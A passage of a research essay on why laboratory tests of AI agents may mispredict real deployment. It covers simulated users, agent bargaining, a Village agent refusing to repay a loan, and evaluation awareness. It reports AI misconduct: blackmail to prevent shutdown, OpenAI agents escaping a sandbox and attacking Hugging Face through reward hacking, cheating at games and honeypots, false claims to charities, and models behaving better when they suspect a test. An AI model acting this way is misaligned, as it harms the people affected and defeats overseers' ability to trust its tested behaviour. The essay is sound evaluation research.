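Persistence did not always succeed. One researcher tried more than 14 variations of a false claim to authority, and the agent rejected all of them. Several people tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. The agent had recognised that impostor in a conversation where it had already noted suspicious behaviour, but accepted the same person in a new conversation, where it had no record of the earlier attempts.

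Like the Village, the study shows that agents can fail in these ways, but not how often they do. The researchers did not document every unsuccessful attack. The participants were AI researchers whom the team had encouraged to attack, so even a complete count would be a poor guide to what ordinary correspondents would achieve.

### Requests and persistent opponents

These cases differ in how much the other party had to do, which determines how elaborate a laboratory substitute has to be.

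| Behaviour | What the other party did | What a laboratory would need |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in outreach emails | Nothing | A goal, an outbox and suitable notes |
| Running a stranger's commands | Asked | One scripted request |
| Belief in the 93-person list | Said that it existed | One scripted message from another agent |
| The growing claim about Heifer | Sent a form rejection | That reply, followed by several sessions of note-keeping |
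| Accepting an impostor as the owner | Tried repeatedly until one attempt worked | Many different attempts |
| Agreeing to leave its own server | Rejected one concession after another | A real offence in the agent's history and an opponent who adapts |

For the first three, a short episode may be enough to make the behaviour appear. For the last two, a test that makes a single attempt can be badly misleading. If attempt *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of succeeding when all the earlier ones have failed, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

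$$P = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Suppose an opponent's first attempt has a 2% chance of success. If the chance stays at 2%, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 18%. If the opponent learns from each failure and the chance rises by one percentage point each time, reaching 11% on the tenth attempt, that probability is 49%. These numbers are invented, but a laboratory that only repeats the first attempt would measure the 2% and miss the rise.

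The chances can also fall, because an agent with a memory may become suspicious of someone who keeps trying. Whether persistence helps depends on which side remembers more. In the impersonation case, the person remembered everything, but the agent's suspicion did not carry over to the new conversation. A laboratory that clears both memories between attempts does not test either side's ability to learn from earlier ones.

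### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a language model takes the place of a person. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests such as returning an order or changing a flight. A language model normally plays the customer, following a written description of what the customer wants. The two studies had people play the customer from the same kind of description and kept the agent fixed.

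| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 451, all in the US | About 40 in most groups, from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Tasks | 165, airline and retail | 18, retail only; four per person |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Simulated users | 31 models | GPT-4o in the main comparison |
| Agent's success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Agent's success with simulated users | Up to 77.8% | 50%, fixed by the choice of tasks |

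In the larger study, the agent looked better with most general-purpose models as customers than with people, by up to 14 percentage points. The way the simulated customers behaved may explain the gap. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages as the customer, compared with 15% for people. It almost never wrote a message of three words or fewer, while people did so 29% of the time. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer details at once and to suggest something else when the agent made a mistake. In one task about returning an air purifier, the simulated customer finished in three turns, while the person took eight, giving information only when asked.

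Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. They had sorted the tasks into six levels according to how often GPT-4o succeeded with simulated users in five runs, from 0% to 100%, and chosen three tasks from each. They then measured the average size of the error:

$$E=\sum_i w_i\,|h_i-s_i|$$

Here *hᵢ* is the agent's success rate with people at level *i*, *sᵢ* is its success rate with simulated users, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. For US participants, *E* was 15.1 percentage points, although the overall success rates differed by only about five points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time.

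The first of these gaps may be partly an artefact of the sorting. A task with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some tasks in the lowest group were probably easier than they looked. Sorting cannot easily explain the second gap. GPT-4o averaged about 68% across all the retail tasks, so a task that scored 60% by chance should, if anything, score slightly higher next time. The overestimate on moderately hard tasks is therefore better supported, though it is based on three tasks.

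When Zhou and colleagues compared separate groups of human participants in a similar way, they still found an error of 8.1 points. GPT-4o as a simulated user had an error of 9.6, only slightly more, yet its communication style was among the least lifelike. It scored 31.5 out of 100 for style, while people compared with one another scored 87.4. A simulated user can thus get the average outcome about right while behaving very differently from a person. That may be adequate for ranking agents, but it is poorly suited to studying how an agent comes to deceive or give in, where the course of the conversation matters.

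The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent was responsible for 49% of the simulated failures. In the failures with people, the agent was responsible for about 25% and the user alone for 62%, often because the user misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. Someone improving the agent from simulated failures would concentrate on its execution and could neglect how it handles confused customers. Results also depend on which people take part. Among US participants, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and simulated users matched the second group less closely.

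Attempts to fix this by telling the simulator to be more difficult have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, this made it less polite, as intended, but it also expressed less emotion and hedged about twice as often as people did. The error in the agent's success rate rose from 18 points to 29. Seshadri and colleagues found that a narrower instruction to limit politeness worked better, reducing the gap for some of the groups the simulator had represented worst.

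The benchmark's scoring also replaces the customer's judgment with a database check. In the larger study, participants rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had scored as failures, and they rated a third of its successes as failures or only partly successful. Similarly, a test that counted messages sent would not have measured what recipients thought of the Village's thank-you emails.

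Neither study gave participants motives of their own, since they had no air purifier to return and gained nothing from an undeserved refund. Zhou and colleagues also kept only the conversations in which an automatic check found the role-playing good enough, which probably removed some of the least cooperative people. The results are good evidence that language models talk to agents differently than people do. But the newsroom's customers also differed from simulated customers in what they wanted, and the size of that difference is still unknown.

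### Agents bargaining for other people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the counterparties were AI agents acting for real people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then had an agent with a $100 budget that bargained on Slack for a week without consulting them. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

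Anthropic also ran three parallel copies of the market but did not carry out the deals made in them. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. This allows a comparison of different agents representing the same people and selling the same belongings, which is rare for anything close to a field run. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, to the same buyer.

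An agent therefore appears to bargain better when the other side is weaker. A laboratory that saves money by having a small model play the customer will probably overestimate its agent. Telling the small model to negotiate aggressively may not help much, because Anthropic found that such instructions had no statistically significant effect on what buyers paid, or on what sellers received once it accounted for their higher asking prices.

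Researchers also cannot count on people who get worse deals to complain. Participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the middle. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. In a field run, prices might be the only evidence of such a worse bargain.

Everyone in this market was a colleague, and Anthropic did not make it especially adversarial. The owners could not step in once trading began, so no one could find out what worked on an agent and try it again the next day, as the journalists had.

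## Real money and lasting consequences

Anthropic carried out the deals from only one of its four markets, so employees exchanged goods, such as a folding bike, only for deals made in that market. This probably made no difference to the agents, because the goods changed hands after the bargaining was over. Unless someone had told them which market counted, the agents read the same kind of messages in all four. An agent also owns nothing and cannot spend what it earns, so it is not obvious how real money could affect its behaviour.

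The consequences of an agent's actions can affect its later behaviour by changing the situation it faces. An account it emptied last week is still empty, and it may be unable to sell its bets. People also treat it differently. A lender it has not repaid, for example, will write again in a sterner tone. Consequences can also shape behaviour through training, when developers adjust a model's weights to make behaviour that scored well more likely and decide which versions to keep.

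After a laboratory episode resets, no world remains for the agent's actions to affect, and nobody remembers the agent. The effects of past training remain in the weights, and money may still affect behaviour within the episode. If the agent's state *s* and situation *x* are the same in a real shop and a simulated one, the agent is equally likely to behave a given way in both, whatever happens to the money afterwards. The losses in Project Vend reached the agent as a lower balance, which a simulator can also display. Even the simulated daily fee in Vending-Bench affected how GPT-4o mini behaved. A laboratory therefore has to reproduce whatever real money adds to the agent's later inputs.

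### A loan in play money

In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the goal of earning as much mana as possible in the AI Village. Mana is the play money of Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, which includes a history written by a language model, the agent accepted a loan of 5,000 mana from a user called Bayesian, with Claude Opus 4.5 relaying the messages. According to the title of AI Digest's post about the episode, the agent bet it all on tennis. Bayesian was a real person who expected the mana back.

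*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by an outside observer, floomf2653, reconstructs what happened next using the Village's recordings. On 6 August, the day before the loan was due, Opus 4.6 discovered that it had hallucinated two Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Sinner. Its bets were hard to sell, and it considered selling its Sinner position at a loss to meet the deadline. At that point it seems to have intended to repay the loan.

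Just before two in the afternoon, someone broke into Opus 4.6's Manifold account and sent most of its mana away. The agent had left its access token in a file that others could read. AI Digest's page reports that 1,765 mana was taken and later returned. Half an hour after the theft, a user asked Opus 4.5 to tell Opus 4.6 to send all its mana to the lender. Opus 4.6 sensibly refused to act on a relayed message, but it did make a partial payment of 100 mana.

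Then GLM-5.2, an agent whose goal was to look after the wellbeing of AIs, warned the group about a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 edited its notes, replacing an instruction to ignore spam with "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The next day it said it would not repay the lender even if another user gave it the full amount, because doing so "would gut my balance and directly contradict my goal".

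One user had already sent the agent nearly that much, 5,000 mana, with a message asking it to use the money to repay the loan. Dozens of others sent 10 mana each. A draft post by three Village agents put the resulting balance at over 5,800 mana and described the gifts as the community making up for the theft. floomf2653 points out that Manifold charges 10 mana to send a message, so these users were paying to tell the agent to repay its debt.

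The agents' records of the affair are unreliable in other ways. Opus 4.5 did not recognise messages it had sent the day before and concluded that someone had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this conclusion as another instance of the pattern it was tracking. The machine-written history on AI Digest's page still describes a campaign by impersonators.

To reproduce the refusal, a researcher would first need to know why the agent changed its mind. Its goal cannot fully explain the change, because it had the same goal on the morning of 6 August, when it was looking for a way to pay. floomf2653 thinks the theft, GLM-5.2's warning and the memory edit led directly to the refusal. The order of events fits, but the agent gave its goal as the reason, not the pressure. Both may have contributed. Once its notes classed every request for repayment as pressure, the agent had little reason to put the promise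 ahead of its instruction to maximise its balance.

Researchers could check this using the Village's saved memories. They could start copies of the agent from its notes just before and just after the edit, give each copy enough mana to repay the loan, and have the lender send one polite reminder. If only the copies with the later notes refused to repay, the edit would matter more than the goal. If both groups refused, the shift toward refusing had probably come earlier, perhaps with the theft.

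If a short episode had offered the agent a loan and asked whether it would repay, the agent would probably have said yes. It refused after a bad bet, a theft and an afternoon of messages from annoyed people. None of these required the currency to have cash value. People stole mana, gave it away and lost their tempers over it, and their reactions ended up in the agent's notes. For a laboratory studying this behaviour, replacing a scripted lender with real people would matter more than replacing play money with dollars.

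Models also fail to pay their debts when the creditor is simulated. In Andon Labs' September tests, GPT-6 Sol kept goods without paying for them. It also made the most money of the three new models and won three of four games in which they competed at one location. The same report describes Claude Opus 5.5 misleading suppliers about terms they had already agreed. Both models dealt with simulated suppliers, and neither was the borrower on Manifold, so the similarity shows only that an agent can leave a bill unpaid without a human creditor.

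### When an episode ends on the due date

The end of an episode can also change what it pays an agent to do. Suppose that a borrower who repays *R* can expect further loans, each worth an average profit of *g*, and that δ is the chance that the run continues from one loan to the next. An agent that cares only about its balance should repay if

$$g\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \geq R$$

The left side is the expected profit from all future loans. If *R* is 5,150 mana (the sum Opus 4.6 mentioned when it refused) and the profit per loan is 300 mana (an invented figure), δ has to be at least 94.5%. If the episode ends on the due date, δ is zero and repaying can only lower the final balance.

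An agent might therefore repay throughout a field run because it wants to borrow again, then default in a laboratory episode that ends at the deadline. The opposite error is possible when the laboratory asks for a decision on the day of the loan and never reaches the deadline. Language models rarely work through such a formula, but Opus 4.6's stated reason for refusing was a similar comparison that included nothing for future loans. Before comparing default rates, researchers should make sure the agent expects the same future in both settings. They could run some episodes well past the due date and let the lender's reaction affect whether anyone lends to the agent again.

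### Trading with real funds

Manifold's mana is not real money, so trading with it doesn't show whether real money would make an agent more careful. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research company Nof1 in October and November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money for about two and a half weeks. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 lost between about 31% and 63%.

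The results prove that models can lose real money quickly, but they are weak evidence about skill and weaker still about the effect of stakes. If an account holds a position worth *L* times its capital in a coin whose price typically moves by a fraction σ per day, the standard deviation of its return after *T* days is roughly

$$L\,\sigma\sqrt{T}$$

If a trader holds a position of five times its capital for 17 days and the price moves by about 3% a day, the standard deviation of its return is about 62%. A trader who tossed a coin to decide whether to bet on a rise or a fall could easily have finished first or last. The position size and daily moves are only illustrative, but borrowing to trade makes large gains and losses likely whether or not the trader has any skill.

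To find out whether real money changes how a model trades, researchers would have to run the same model with the same prompt and prices in both a real account and a simulated one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also traded in the simulated hedge fund of Menon and colleagues, but they measured goal drift rather than how much risk the agents took, so their study does not provide this comparison.

Comparing profits would also be expensive. If returns have a standard deviation of 62%, researchers would need about 600 real and 600 paper accounts, all independent, to detect a ten-point difference in average return 80% of the time, the usual standard. At $10,000 each, the real accounts would take $6 million per model. Position sizes, borrowing and whether the agent keeps to its own loss limits depend less on luck than profits do. Researchers could also show the agent the same prices at the same moment in a real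 and a paper account and compare its next orders, which would remove much of the market noise.

In such a test, the two accounts might differ very little at first. An order of a few thousand dollars barely moves the price of a heavily traded coin, so the agent reads nearly the same figures whether its orders are real or simulated. The difference would grow where the simulation left something out, such as fees, failed orders, or other traders who see an agent's position and bet against it. It could also grow if the prompt described only one account as real, but that would test the effect of the agent's beliefs about the money rather than the effect of trading with real money.

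### Real and hypothetical payments to people

Experimental economists have compared real and hypothetical payments for decades, because paying participants is expensive. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much participants could earn for performing well. Most often, higher pay had no effect on average performance, although it tended to reduce the variation between people. It helped in tasks where extra effort improves the result, such as remembering items, and could hurt where trying harder is counterproductive. Camerer and Hogarth found no replicated study in which raising pay alone eliminated people's departures from rational choice.

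Hypothetical questions are less reliable when they ask people what they would pay. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same method to measure stated and actual payments. In the median comparison, people said they would pay 1.35 times what they actually paid, and in some the ratio was far higher.

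Neither result transfers directly to language models. Pay motivates people who can spend it and who find concentration tiring, but a model cannot spend money, and whether it works harder for a larger sum depends on its training. The closest equivalent to effort may be how long the model reasons before answering, which researchers could measure while varying the amount at stake in the prompt.

Stated and actual payments also differ because people know that a hypothetical question will cost them nothing. A model has no money of its own to lose in either case. It might still reproduce the gap, since it learned from text by people who answered both kinds of question, or it might treat every sum in a prompt the same way. The human experiments are a reason to test whether calling the money real or hypothetical changes what a model does, but the factor of 1.35 should not be used to correct a rate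 measured in the laboratory.

### Impossible goals with and without a score

A score that developers use to train or choose models could matter more than money, because it can change the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an evaluation escaped their supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the agents involved had impossible tasks, and OpenAI thinks the main cause was reward hacking, which means raising a score in ways its designers did not intend.

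The AI Village's team contrasts this with its own agents. When it asked them to reduce global poverty and suffering, it did not see them turn to desperate strategies. The team suggests this is because nobody rewards or selects the agents for success, and the agents probably know it. If the team is right, Village runs would underestimate what the same models do when a score matters.

The two settings differ in many other ways, however.

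| | AI Village | OpenAI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 27, each a different model, in the main group | About 1,200 instances of two models |
| Intended contact | Internet access and a group chat | No internet and no way to communicate |
| Cybersecurity safeguards | Always on | On in some runs |
| Help from people | A helpdesk address in every prompt | No instructions for reaching the researchers |
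| Hard goals | Open-ended, such as reducing poverty | Tasks that a grader scored |

The difference in the number of agents could by itself produce a contrast. If each agent had an independent 1 in 500 chance of starting something drastic, the chance of at least one case would be 91% among 1,200 agents and about 5% among 27. The real figures would differ, because the Village's agents run for much longer and copies of one model do not behave independently. Even so, the absence of an incident among a handful of agents is weak evidence that the incident needed a reward.

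"Impossible" also means different things in the two settings. An agent can't end global poverty from a chat room, but it can build a web page, send some letters and report progress. A graded task with no valid solution offers no such partial success, and the only way to pass may be to interfere with the grading. While working on the poverty goal, the Village's agents falsely told charities that Heifer International used their benefits checker. This is far less serious than attacking a company, but it suggests that an agent will invent some success even when it is under little pressure to succeed.

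Village agents also cheat when there is a score but no prize. The team caught o3 cheating on a personality test and GPT-5.5 cheating at Wordle, a word game. In a chess tournament the agents organised, only the Claude models refused to let a chess program play for them. In the summer of 2026, many agents given the goal of maximising a number spent time reasoning about how to adjust the scoring. Opus 4.6 had a goal of that kind when it refused to repay its loan.

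This conduct makes the absence of reward in the Village a less convincing explanation, but reward could still matter. Developers had trained these models before they joined the Village, and a habit of chasing scores could persist in the weights even when scores no longer have consequences. Evaluation scores do not necessarily change a model's weights either. If the OpenAI agents' scores did not, those agents differed from the Village's less in the rewards they received than in having a grader to satisfy and no honest way to satisfy it.

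A laboratory could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same model an impossible task with and without a grader, and telling some copies that their results would decide which model the developer keeps. To study the effect of training, it would compare versions of a model saved before and after reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward successful attempts. The environment would have to be properly isolated, with a harmless way to tamper with the score and a person the agent could ask for help.

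Telling an agent that its score matters may affect it even when the statement is false. In the OpenAI incident, some agents changed their reasoning or priorities because of deadlines that did not exist.

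## Whether the agent takes the situation to be real

A made-up deadline can only hurry an agent that believes it is real, and the other fictional details of a laboratory episode also depend on the agent's belief. If a model suspects that its employer and the person it could harm do not exist, its behavior is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real person.

### What gives a test away

Researchers building a short scenario tend to include only what it needs. The agent's inbox holds a dozen emails, nearly all of them relevant, while a real one would hold thousands. The files are tidy, the incriminating message is easy to find, and one tempting shortcut stands out because the honest ways to finish the task are blocked. Any of these can happen in a real office, but the combination is much more common in tests.

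OpenAI has published a similar list of signs that a model is being evaluated. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the list includes inconsistent replies from tools, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Each generation of models detects these signs more easily, so a scenario can look artificial to a new model even if it seemed realistic to the previous one.

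Adding detail to a scenario may not make an agent more likely to take it as real. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, which tested open-weight models, attributes their suspicion to how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario looked. For example, a model might accept a thinly described company but find it implausible that anyone would give an email assistant that task.

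A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it thinks someone is grading its ethics, or it may decide the people are fictional and see no harm in deceiving them. It may also recognise the test but misjudge what it measures. Infobae describes evidence of this from a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published in November 2026. They tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

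Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, presumably because the warning then looked like part of an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test and real situations only approximately.

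### The blackmail scenario

The best-known example of a model behaving differently depending on whether it says a situation is real comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025). In the scenario, an agent handling email for a fictional company learns from the inbox that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down that afternoon. Nobody suggests blackmail, but the scenario leaves the agent few other ways to prevent the shutdown. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

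The researchers then repeated the experiment with an added instruction to consider, before acting, whether the situation was a test or a real deployment. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it said it was a test.

This difference is striking, but it is a correlation. The researchers did not assign beliefs to runs. The model produced both the stated belief and the action, so something else in the run could have caused both. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that runs come in two kinds, depending on how the model's reasoning happens to begin.

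| Start of the reasoning | Share of runs | Model calls it a test | Model blackmails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached and cautious | 50% | 92% | 2% |
| Absorbed in the plot | 50% | 8% | 60% |

In this example, the belief has no effect, because within each kind of run the model is equally likely to blackmail whether it has called the situation real or a test. Yet a researcher who sorted the runs by the model's statement would find blackmail in 55.4% of the "real" runs and 6.6% of the "test" runs, almost exactly the rates Anthropic found. An existing inclination to use the affair may also lead the model to take the story seriously. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of right and wrong guesses has the same weakness, since they too sorted runs by what the model wrote.

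Asking an agent whether its situation is real may also create some of the suspicion being measured. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used agentic misalignment scenarios and found that most open-weight models almost never mentioned a test. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated the awareness even in capable models. Figures are much higher for other models and measures. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the company Neo Research ran a version of Anthropic's test and scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for recognising the test and adjusting to it, GLM 5.1 at 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 17%.

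### Changing the belief but not the scenario

To isolate the effect of an agent's belief about whether its situation is real, researchers have to change that belief while keeping the scenario the same. The easiest way is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, did this in a task about bets and donations. Telling the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them.

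The blogger peralice (2026) ran a similar test in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a honeypot, a task that contains a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The test took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

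If the result holds up, it would affect comparisons between models. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of honeypots, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the gap may mostly reflect Fable 5.2 recognising honeypots rather than being more honest. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws, and peralice thinks it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

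The effect of such a sentence also varies between models. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues told ten mostly older models either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. This changed how often the models followed a rule by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. However, believing that it is monitored is different from believing that its situation is not real, since a company can monitor an agent that is doing real work.

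Telling an agent in the prompt that someone is measuring its behaviour can change what it believes, but the agent may also take this as a hint to be careful, much as an employee would. Steering avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Researchers look for a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that appears when the model recognises a test. They then strengthen or weaken that pattern as the model writes.

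In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains that Anthropic weakened patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to fake or suspicious content. This made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Its measured rate of misalignment rose from about zero to roughly 8%.

The same steering method had less effect on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model, describes modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful instructions, and little change elsewhere (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, 2026). It also offers a benign explanation. The model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test. If so, it would do the same check in real use, and steering would have removed a working safeguard. A rise in bad behaviour under steering therefore doesn't show that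 the unsteered model behaved well only because it thought it was being tested.

Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning directly, but Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) summarise conflicting results in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. In one study, inserting or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, but in another, on open-weight models, it had at most a small effect on answers. They also note that steering in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) made some models behave better and others worse.

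Editing the reasoning may have little effect because the stated thought need not drive the behaviour. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, worked with models trained to write code in a slightly different style when a task looks like a test. They resampled the reasoning until it no longer mentioned a test, and the difference in style remained, at 7.0 percentage points in the main model and 65.3 in a smaller one.

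### How often models suspect a test

The effect of a belief on a laboratory's results also depends on how often the model holds it. If *q* is the share of occasions that the model takes for tests, and *b*<sub>T</sub> and *b*<sub>R</sub> are its rates of some behaviour on those occasions and on the rest, the weighted sum over an agent's states reduces to two terms:

$$P(B) = q\,b_T + (1-q)\,b_R$$

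Prompting and steering give some idea of the difference between the two rates, but *q* is harder to measure. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, and each common method measures only part of this.

Most developers have another model search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested. By this measure, *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports a rate of 10% to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. But the search misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified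 45.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. The spontaneous remarks alone would have suggested that the problem was shrinking. However, asking afterwards may prompt a judgement that the model had not made while it was working.

A model's activations might reveal suspicion that it doesn't mention. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of six open-weight models. At the best layer of each model, the classifier ranked a test prompt as more test-like than a real one more than 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But its scores correlated only weakly with what the models wrote (below 0.19). The classifier may be detecting unstated suspicion, or only differences in how benchmark questions and ordinary chats look.

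To find out, researchers need to know when a model really suspects a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a "§" to its answer whenever it thought it was being evaluated, but not to mention this in its reasoning. None of the methods they tried reliably predicted the symbol from the model's activations. The symbol also worked poorly for agents. In scenarios based on the blackmail study, it appeared in 0.4% of runs even when the prompt stated that the scenario was an evaluation, although the original model had mentioned being tested in 13.5%.

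Training can unintentionally make a model more suspicious that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces the development of o3 during reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which o3 mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though it had not trained on tests of that kind. Despite this increase, its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended up about where it had started.

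For Anthropic's newest models, an investigator model examines each audit transcript with tools for reading activations. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of transcripts reached that score. The shares were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

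As cheema objects, the card gives little idea of which way the choices went or by how much. The 43% would include both a model that refused to blackmail because it sensed a test and one that went along with the blackmail for the same reason. peralice's honeypot suggests that Fable 5.2, released alongside Mythos 5.2, cheats less when it knows about the test, but cheating on a programming task is very different from lying to a charity.

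### Field agents that suspect a simulation

An agent in a field run acts in the real world but may not know it. Tekofsky reports that in early 2025, Village agents occasionally thought they were human and planned events they would attend in person. By the end of the year, they more often assumed that they were in training or an evaluation. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro gave the date as "Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation". The model had a real computer and internet access, and that month the agents were sending thank-you emails to real people.

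The agents were partly right to think they were being evaluated, since the AI Village exists to find out what agents do, its staff choose the goals, and anyone can watch. But they would be wrong to conclude that the people who receive their emails are invented. That belief is more dangerous in a field run than the belief that they are being evaluated, because an agent that held it might treat strangers as characters in an exercise. Gemini's phrase doesn't show that it believed this, and may have been only a habit of speech. Researchers could search the Village's logs for such remarks and check whether the agents that made them then treated outsiders differently.

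A field run can also give agents good reason to think they are subjects of an experiment. In Masumori, Doi and colleagues' *OpenLife* (2026), six agents ran for about twelve weeks with persistent memory, internet access and a way to receive payments. Each had a budget to live on, and running out counted as death. The researchers did not include their description of the project as an experiment in artificial life in the agents' prompts, but they did not hide it either, and the agents learned of it. Several discussed the research and proposed changes to the system, and the team adopted some of them. Masumori and colleagues call the agents "not wholly naive subjects" and concede that exposure to the project may have primed some of the agents' reflections about themselves.

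In late April 2026, the researchers also removed a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents they were artificial life "living in the real world". The agents then started far more activity on their own. The team made several changes during the run, so it cannot say how much of the increase came from the new description. A prompt frames an agent's situation in the field much as it does in a laboratory. A stranger bought a book by one of the agents for $5, but a fake sale could have produced the same notice.

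Agents therefore doubt their situation to different degrees in the field and in the laboratory, and this affects how researchers should correct a laboratory result. Suppose that an agent takes 80% of laboratory episodes and 20% of similar field situations for tests, and that this belief causes the whole difference in blackmail rates. The shares are invented, and nobody has shown that the difference is causal. Under these assumptions, the formula gives a blackmail rate of about 16% in the laboratory and 45% in the field. A researcher who kept only the laboratory runs that the agent called real would predict 55% for the field, which is ten points too high because the agent still takes some field situations for tests.

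### Tests built from real conversations

One way to make an episode look real is to build it from real material. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes a random sample of de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cuts each one off after a user's message. The model they plan to release writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the team runs the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

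These replayed conversations arouse about as little suspicion as real ones. The table compares them with conventional tests, all run with GPT-5.2. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario.

| | Real traffic | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy of the model classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
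| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 1.20% |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

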